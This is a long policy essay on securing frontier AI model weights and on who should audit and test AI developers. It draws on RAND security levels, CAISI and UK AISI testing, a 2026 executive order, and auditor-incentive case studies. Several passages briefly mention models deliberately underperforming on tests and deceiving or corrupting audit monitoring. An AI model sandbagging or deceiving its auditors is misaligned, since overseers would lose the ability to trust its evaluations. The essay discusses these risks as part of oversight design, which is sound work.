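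Government authorisation has not always kept out hackers linked to foreign states. In 2023 hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email in Microsoft's Exchange Online, although the government had authorised Microsoft's cloud email for official use. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and recommended that FedRAMP hold special reviews of authorised services. FedRAMP's many controls and private assessments had not made Microsoft fix the weaknesses in time.

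An authorisation is also limited to a particular system. In 2025, Amazon obtained approval to offer Anthropic's Claude models in its government cloud at the High level. That approval covers the service agencies use, not the research systems where Anthropic trains new models.

### Where the private market stops

Stein and colleagues call security audits relatively standardised when they recommend a private market, but unstandardised when they discuss the cost of checking a developer. Both descriptions are accurate if they apply to different parts of an audit.

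Private firms are suited to checking that controls exist and work against criminals, at security levels 1 to 3. Assessors know how to examine access lists, security updates, staff vetting and data centre locks, and CMMC shows that a government can write criteria for private firms to apply. Penetration testing of ordinary company networks is also an established trade, although two teams may find different weaknesses. A public authority could leave this work to accredited firms and inspect samples of it.

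The second fits protection for know-how, defences designed specifically for model weights, and any claim to withstand attack by a state. RAND calls its 2026 framework for know-how "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so a company can use it to assess its position, but it sets no pass mark. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines its target as protection that could "plausibly" defeat top-priority state operations. An auditor can check that Larkfield has built the right defences, but to judge whether the whole system could plausibly hold out, she must also judge an opponent she may know little about.

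Much of the knowledge an auditor needs is secret. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even some senior security experts did not know about certain tools or thought them impossible. A private auditor who relied on published cases would therefore tend to underestimate the threat, and she could not discover the mistake from her own work. A government could brief her if she had a security clearance, but it would then decide whether to clear her and what to tell her. CMMC assessors undergo a government background investigation, which does not in itself give them a clearance.

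Her findings would also be dangerous, because a report on the weak points of a developer's strongest defences could save a hostile state years of work. Stein and colleagues recognise this by excluding "certain kinds of security audits" from their claim that a leak would not harm the public. The exception matters most for audits that examine defences against states.

A realistic security test needs a mock attacker as capable as the real one. In nuclear power, an industry Stein and colleagues studied, the regulator runs "force-on-force" inspections, in which a mock attacking force tries to overcome a plant's guards. A comparable test of a developer's digital defences would need people with experience of state operations, many of whom work for governments or under government-controlled contracts. Some tests of the models themselves may also need secret information.

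Developers also probably would not buy enough of this protection unprompted. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Larkfield would weigh the cost of a level 5 data centre against its own losses from theft, but not against the harm to people later attacked with the stolen model.

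Private firms lack the classified knowledge that public assessors can draw on, but public assessment has its own risks. Governments lose secrets too, and RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies. A developer may also fear that inspectors from its own government will take what they came to protect, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic companies. These risks are good reasons to have public assessors inspect on site without carrying anything away, and to limit who reads their report.

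Private specialists with security clearances could collect much of the evidence, while a public body tells them which attackers to consider and judges the result. The private work could come first, as it does in CMMC, where government assessors at level 3 build on a private assessment that the contractor has already passed.

A developer that expects attacks by states still needs the private audit, because each class of attacker on RAND's scale has all the abilities of the classes below it. A foreign agency that finds one of Larkfield's three forgotten accounts can use it as a criminal would, without having to reveal its best tools.

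## Who should run tests that need inside access or secret information?

In a security audit, private specialists with clearances can collect evidence for a public body to judge. Tests of the models themselves may need a similar arrangement when the tester has to see inside the model or use information that a government keeps secret. These needs often coincide, but a researcher who studies whether a model deliberately does badly on tests needs access to its internals but not to classified information. A weapons specialist could ask a released chatbot classified questions through an ordinary account, although the developer's servers would then store the questions.

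Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in such tests when the risk is critical. Brundage and colleagues would give most of the work to private auditors and have the government set the rules.

### What inside access offers a tester and a thief

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A "helpful-only" version lacks this training and answers almost anything. Brundage and colleagues argue that testers need versions without safeguards to put an upper bound on the risk, because safeguards can fail. But a criminal would need only a tester's stolen login to get the same help from the model. The tester's transcripts are also dangerous once an expert has marked which answers would work.

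A model's written reasoning helps a tester tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it, but a rival could train its own model on that reasoning if the record leaked. Brundage and colleagues note that developers may also worry about sharing an auditor with their competitors.

Training a model further to bring out its dormant abilities also shows what a thief could get out of stolen weights. This training produces a copy that may be more dangerous than the original, so the tester has to delete that copy and be able to prove she did.

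Testers can study a model's internals most safely on the developer's own machines, under a "de facto white-box" arrangement that stops them from copying the weights. They then need a way to check that the machines hold the right model.

The law can also limit who runs these tests. Brundage and colleagues mention that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, and that even a model's answers about nuclear technology can be sensitive. A private firm with international staff might have to keep some of its best people off a test.

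### Why a public body might do it better

Suppose Larkfield's helpful-only model explains how to overcome a difficulty in working with a pathogen. A university biologist might mark the answer as routine advice, while a government biologist with a security clearance may know that this difficulty caused an earlier weapons programme to fail. An intelligence agency has a similar advantage in cybersecurity because it may know of unpublished software flaws.

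A legislature can also give a public body the right to demand a model, enter a building or stop a release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes an international network of public institutes that could pause development if the risks are unacceptable. A private auditor can refuse to sign a report, but she can't stop a release unless a law or contract makes it depend on her signature.

Public testers also have no client to please, at least in principle. But when access is voluntary, an institute depends on the developer's cooperation, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, much as a private evaluator does.

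### What the American and British institutes do

The main American testing body is CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST, its parent agency, announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models.

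These tests often go well beyond black-box access. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. The centre can therefore combine inside access with secret information, which few private evaluators can do. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

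Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes' tests before release found safety problems, which developers then fixed. The British institute also helps to develop methods. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that in October it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

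Neither institute certifies models as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that the British one has said evaluations cannot currently do this. A developer that mentions a government test in its release documents has shown that officials examined the model, not that they approved it.

### A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

In June 2026 President Trump gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role in testing AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

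The order also calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered.
- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases a covered model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

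Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. That may be earlier than the public release, which press reports often describe as the end of the period. The order also bars using this section to create a compulsory licence.

The designation depends only on cyber abilities. Under the order's wording, it would not cover a model that could help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking, so the developer would have to arrange a test through the Commerce Department's centre or elsewhere.

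Outsiders know little about how the White House's framework for testing AI models works. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House finalised the framework that month but had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It reportedly leaves out open models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Anyone can study the internals of an open model after release, but by then the government has lost its chance to prepare.

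### The case for private auditors with deep access

Brundage and colleagues accept that public agencies can test models well, but doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, because the work needs rare skills and sustained access, and the technology changes quickly. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do the work while the government sets minimum requirements for competence and independence, supervises the auditors and punishes negligent or misleading audits.

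They also argue against concentrating power in government. Governments will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and decide how to use AI for national security. If governments also did most of the auditing, one institution would control both the evidence about a model and the response to it. Private auditors have different incentives and make different mistakes, so one body is more likely to notice another's errors or abuses.

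How much access auditors need depends on how sure an audit's readers must be. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the reasoning visible and filters that can be switched off; some internal documents | No glaring problem, but much rests on the company's word | Abilities that are hard to bring out; deliberate concealment |
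| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety cases, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Direct evidence supports the findings in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process; continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
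| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The levels describe how much a reader can trust the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could find with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. Level 4 draws on arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think a future agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level.

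They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best available. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that have had a system within three months of the best during the past year. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year if developers and auditors invested in it. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but were very unsure of both dates.

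METR's November study of research automation at Anthropic resembles a level 2 audit in length and depth of access. But it concentrated on one kind of risk, while a level 2 audit would also look at the company's practices more broadly.

The two proposals disagree about who should run tests at level 1 but nearly agree about level 4. Brundage and colleagues call the access at level 1 black-box, although a tester who can read the model's reasoning and switch off its filters has what is usually called grey-box access. They would accept a single evaluation organisation at this level, whereas Stein and colleagues would want a public body involved if the test concerned a critical risk. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues also think government involvement is probably necessary, for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

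### Testing for help with biological weapons

Suppose Larkfield must find out whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The two proposals would apply to this test roughly as follows.

| Step | Public body leads | Private auditor leads |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test | Government specialists use classified knowledge of the threat | The auditor hires biosecurity specialists and follows public standards |
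| Get the model | By law, or under an agreement with Larkfield | Under a contract with standard terms |
| Run the test | Officials, appointed experts and senior Larkfield staff work together | The auditor's team works in a secure environment that Larkfield cannot watch |
| Judge the result | The public body decides what the answers mean | The lead auditor takes responsibility, and an oversight body can inspect the work |

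Both sides need people who can draw out a model's full capabilities and people who know about weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect few organisations to have both, so they suggest that a lead auditor subcontract specialists. Government bodies could also contribute. Stein and colleagues would also allow a public authority to appoint outside experts. Both proposals allow a mixed team, but they differ on who leads it and whose judgement counts.

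Such a team could divide the work so that its private engineers never learn the dangerous questions. A cleared official writes the questions and the marking key. The engineers set up the model and check the software with harmless questions, and a weapons specialist reads the model's answers to the real ones. But the engineers then can't see why the model failed a question, so they may overlook a technical fault that lowered its score. Clearing at least one engineer to read everything would reduce that problem.

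The team also needs a suitable place to work. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential records in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. AI auditors could similarly work on site or on monitored devices. Software may also eventually help. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK institute to try a system that uses protected areas of a chip to hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. By January 2026 they had used it only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

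Even a perfectly secure test can be hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to guide a beginner through hands-on work. A bad result is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can achieve, and then looking for a practical test that comes close to it.

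Such a trial would need many volunteers, most of them without clearances, so it would have to use unclassified material and harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Universities and private evaluators could run it with public money, as Thurnherr and colleagues recommend for studies that need no classified information. Officials with access to secret information could then judge whether the harmless tasks were fair substitutes.

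The choice of tester also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers must show that a model is dangerous before they restrict it. In that case the government needs its own testers, or at least ones it appoints, who can build a convincing case even if the developer objects. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals the same review covers, would require the developer to show that the model is safe. A private auditor could then assemble much of the evidence, and the government would need only enough expertise to judge it.

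When a test concerns biological weapons, it is better for a public body to judge the result, because an auditor without classified knowledge may not recognise the answer that matters. This reason doesn't apply to every test that needs inside access. A specialist who looks for signs of deception in a model's internals gains little from a security clearance, so a public authority could appoint a private team to do this work.

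### Small budgets, secrecy and political pressure

The American centre shows how fragile public capacity can be. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give more money to the centre, which tests its models.

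The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Hickok (2026) reports in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the administration told the centre to stop. She accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for the government's own auditors. Companies can learn their scores, but the public can't tell whether the NSA applies the same threshold to all of them.

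Keeping a test question secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this distinction in a September letter with 27 other organisations, including Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity (ARI, 2026). They accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework for national security, but asked it to publish the standards, structure and operating details. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

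Political influence is a harder problem because officials can misuse strong powers as well as weak ones. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed the plan on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money, which could happen even if it did soften its findings.

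In June, the government had already applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market. Forlini reports that officials then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard for outsiders to tell whether safety was the motive.

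This episode supports two opposite conclusions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" and prefers voluntary tests by the existing centre a few weeks before release. But the June decision came without an established testing procedure, and a published threshold and a named tester might have made it easier to challenge. Anthropic or a court could also have compared a private auditor's report on the same model with the government's claim.

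### Leaks and commercial pressure

Private auditors can lose secrets as well. Attackers have already probed METR's systems, and an organisation that held a helpful-only model would be a more attractive target. Brundage and colleagues want contracts that make auditors liable for breaches, and professional or legal penalties for those who mishandle secrets. These measures would encourage auditors to be careful, but they couldn't recover a model once it was stolen.

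Experts are also scarce, and many of those best able to examine an advanced model own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. An auditor who is lenient in the hope of repeat business is harder to catch when her tests need inside access, because few outsiders can repeat them.

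Several auditors can check each other, but each one adds a place from which secrets may leak. Suppose a team has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and each organisation that holds Larkfield's helpful-only model has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of it in a year. For three independent teams at three organisations, the chances are

all three miss the ability: 0.3³ ≈ 3 per cent

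at least one loses control of the model: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 per cent.

These invented figures illustrate a real trade-off. The extra teams cut the chance of missing an ability by a factor of ten but roughly triple the chance of a leak. If all the teams use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same things, so the benefit shrinks while the added risk of a leak stays the same.

Larkfield could avoid much of this trade-off by keeping the model in one secure facility and letting a government team and a private team test it there separately. Each team would write its conclusion before seeing the other's, so a politically convenient result from the government team, or a lenient one from the private team, could be checked against an independent result on the same model. The facility would still need strong protection, and a dishonest tester could still leak what she remembered.

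## What happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors?

An auditor who depends on the audited company for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. If an AI developer can replace a firm that reports a serious failing with one that overlooks it, the strict firm loses income and its rivals learn that leniency wins contracts. Reputation and liability give auditors reasons to be strict. Customers, insurers and regulators stop trusting a firm they know to be lenient, which makes its reports worth less to clients, and a firm that misleads people may owe damages or lose its licence.

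### When leniency pays

A lenient report is profitable for the auditor if

chance that strictness loses the client × income from that client > chance of discovery × loss after discovery.

In the invented example below, each client pays an audit firm $500,000 a year. If the firm writes a strict report, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing that client's fees for five years. A lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, in which case the firm loses half of its other business for five years.

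| | Firm with 200 clients | Firm with 4 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income that leniency saves | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Loss if someone discovers the leniency | $249 million | $3.75 million |
| Expected loss, at a 5 per cent chance of discovery | $12.4 million | $0.19 million |

The large firm does better by being strict, but the small one does better by being lenient unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. This is a problem for AI, because an audit firm that specialises in the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients. A large accounting firm depends less on any one client, although the partner in charge of Larkfield's audit may earn most of her own income from that client.

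Reputation helps only if clients want a report that others will believe. A company that needs the report only to meet a legal requirement may prefer an auditor with a reputation for leniency. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this incentive and cites psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. Liability has a drawback too, because an auditor that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by giving no opinion.

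### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors' incentives change. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a certified firm, which visits in three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, then sends its report to the plant and the regulator.

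The system already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each audit team needed a new certificate every two years. The regulator could also decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

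The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw left 240 under the existing system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
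- Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the existing system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. The first two rows of the table cover particles in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

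| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particle limit, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were above it. Many auditors had apparently made up figures just low enough to pass. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

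A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped.

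Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest reports changed the worst polluters' behaviour because those plants had serious penalties to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants less than 50 per cent over it.

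### Which change made the difference

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed, because every plant under the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. If plants could choose their auditors, audit firms would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

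The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the existing system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

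Attracting more honest firms does not explain why auditors reported more truthfully under the new system's incentives. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Within the same firm, auditors reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as compliant under the new system.

Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, using what they call strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

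### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that issues a security usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had given the top rating in 2006. Rating such complex products brought in 44 per cent of its revenue that year, up from 33 per cent in 2000.

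Many people without a conflict of interest also misjudged the housing market, so bad forecasts alone would not prove that the agencies were lenient to please clients. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer stronger evidence. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

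Credit ratings resemble judgements about AI risk more closely than pollution audits do. A rating forecasts a rare event, and nobody could recheck it with an instrument ten days later. Three agencies dominated the market and had valuable reputations, but this did not keep their standards high. Researchers could look for patterns across the thousands of securities the agencies rated, but AI developers release too few major models for a similar study.

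### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of Boeing's employees check designs on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

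A committee of the US House of Representatives published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the delegates who replied said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA.

Boeing's delegates were employees of the company they checked, so they were more like an internal auditor at Larkfield than an outside firm. An outside auditor can lose one client and keep her job. The case is a closer parallel for public oversight than for private auditing. Stein and colleagues rank aircraft second among their nine regimes for the involvement of public bodies, but this formal involvement did not help when the regulator lacked the information to notice what its delegates had missed. Delegation does not always end badly.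 American airlines had no passenger deaths in accidents between February 2009 and April 2018, although manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout.

### Audits of large online platforms

The closest precedent for AI is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance with the Act. Some of these companies, including Google and Meta, also develop advanced AI. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026, which brings OpenAI under the same rules.

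Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which the companies published in late 2024. Holznagel read most of the reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found them unambitious. EY had agreed with Meta that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. For its audit criteria, EY mostly copied the text of each legal duty and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Facebook, for example, defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts such definitions checks whether the company meets its own reading of the law.

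The Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to society, such as threats to public health or elections. This duty is the closest in the Act to what an AI developer promises in a safety framework. Auditors mostly checked that the company had a documented process and rarely asked whether it had identified the right risks. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to express any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 services and found significant problems even in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices.

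Auditors also withheld opinions where the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, arguing that the Commission might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The first auditors of four services, including AliExpress, gave no opinion on how the services handled systemic risks. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Act.

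The social network X, which the Commission was also investigating, replaced a stricter auditor after the first round. That auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to issue negative opinions on risk management. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected the risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. X and AliExpress were the only two of the original 19 services to change auditors. The switch does not prove that X wanted a more lenient firm, since changing auditors is legal and some other EU rules require it.

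KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) finds that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the first two rounds of audits, while the share of positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. KPMG, which audits platforms under the Act, describes this as steady improvement. The platforms may well have improved, but more lenient auditors would produce the same figures, and the second round also included more services.

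Some evidence shows that auditors are willing to report failures at the companies that choose and pay them. In the second round, they gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion. In the third round, which companies were still publishing at the start of December 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI, which Pornhub had kept as its auditor despite the previous year's criticism, rejected Pornhub's reasons and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

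The auditors reported failures more readily when a duty was specific. In the second round, the duty that received negative opinions most often was to notify people promptly of decisions on content they had reported and tell them how to appeal. An auditor can check that by sampling notices and looking at their dates, but has no comparable test for whether a platform has done enough to protect elections. AI developers' promises also vary in how specific they are, from requiring a signature before release to keeping risk at an "acceptable" level.

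### Which lenient audits a second auditor would catch

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a pollution reading has a true value, so the second tester, who used the same method at the same place, could expect roughly the same number. How far someone can repeat an AI audit depends on the type of audit.

| Type of audit | What a second auditor can repeat | How a lenient auditor could escape notice | Chance of catching her |
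|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box test with a fixed method | The same questions, on the same version of the model | Make little effort, choose easy questions, or report a score just under the limit | Highest |
| Compliance audit | The search through logs, approvals and dates | Choose a convenient sample, or read vague promises generously | Medium |
| Adequacy assessment | The reasoning, but not a measurement of the risk itself | Give the developer the benefit of every doubt | Lowest |

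Suppose Larkfield's auditor reports a score of 45 per cent on 300 virology questions, and a second tester gets 62 per cent with 300 new questions of the same difficulty. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 300 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 300) ≈ 4 percentage points,

so a gap of 17 points is more than four standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance. Someone should then find out whether the first auditor was lenient, made a mistake or tested a different version. If the scores were 49 and 53 per cent, on either side of Larkfield's limit of 50, the gap would be only one standard error and would prove nothing. An auditor who wants to please Larkfield can therefore safely shade a result that is close to the limit.

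The auditors in Gujarat skewed their results in a similar way, but the researchers could detect it because hundreds of readings were bunched just below the limit. Six developers with a few releases a year would produce too few results for anyone to distinguish such a pattern from coincidence. A second tester can reduce the uncertainty by using the original questions or a much larger set of new ones, provided Larkfield has kept the tested version available.

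The high ranking of black-box tests in the table applies only to the reported score. If a second team finds an ability the auditor missed, that doesn't show she was lenient, since she may have had less skill or time. Her effort is easier to judge if she agreed beforehand how many hours to spend and which methods to try.

In a compliance audit, the second auditor can open the same release log and see that the chief risk officer signed a day late. She can also draw her own sample, in case the first auditor let Larkfield pick the files. Rechecking records and interviews has drawbacks that retesting smoke or water does not, because the company produces the records and staff may answer more carefully the second time they are asked.

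Adequacy assessments are the hardest to recheck. Experts may disagree about whether Larkfield's safeguards reduce the risk of a catastrophe to an acceptable level because they have different views about attackers, future models or what counts as acceptable. A second reviewer can catch factual errors, such as the miscounted survey answer that METR found in Anthropic's risk report, but she cannot easily show that an auditor weighed the same facts more favourably in order to keep a client. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not settle the question either, because most years would pass without one even if the safeguards were too weak.

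This ranking divides the governance audits that Stein and colleagues would leave to a private market. A firm that checks a client's approvals runs some risk of being caught if it audits badly, so concern for its reputation and fear of liability give it a reason to be careful. That risk is very small when the firm judges whether the client's limits are safe enough, so its independence has to come from how it is appointed and paid.

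### The case for letting clients pay

Defenders of client-paid audits can argue that they are faster to arrange, since a public tender may take longer than the gap between two releases. A developer can also choose auditors who understand its systems and keep them from one year to the next, whereas random assignment would make a new auditor learn those systems from the start. Duflo and colleagues accept this point for complex work such as financial audits, and suggest that assignments there could last longer than a year.

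A reputation for accuracy can be worth money to an auditor even in a corrupt market. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat charged higher prices. A developer that sells to hospitals or banks may likewise want an auditor those customers trust, and being strict can then help an audit firm win business.

Arthur Andersen is the usual example of what an audit firm can lose. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees, when its client Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 for destroying Enron documents. Clients left, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

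The threat of ruin had not made Andersen strict enough, however. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose than to gain from a lenient audit. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who handled its account. Andersen's fall left only four large firms, which makes it harder to punish another firm the same way. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax, US prosecutors accepted $456 million and closer supervision instead of putting the firm on trial.

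Public inspectors have failed too. Gujarat's high court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed unable to enforce the pollution limits. The regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and it barely reviewed the audit reports because it assumed they were false. In the 737 MAX case, the House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

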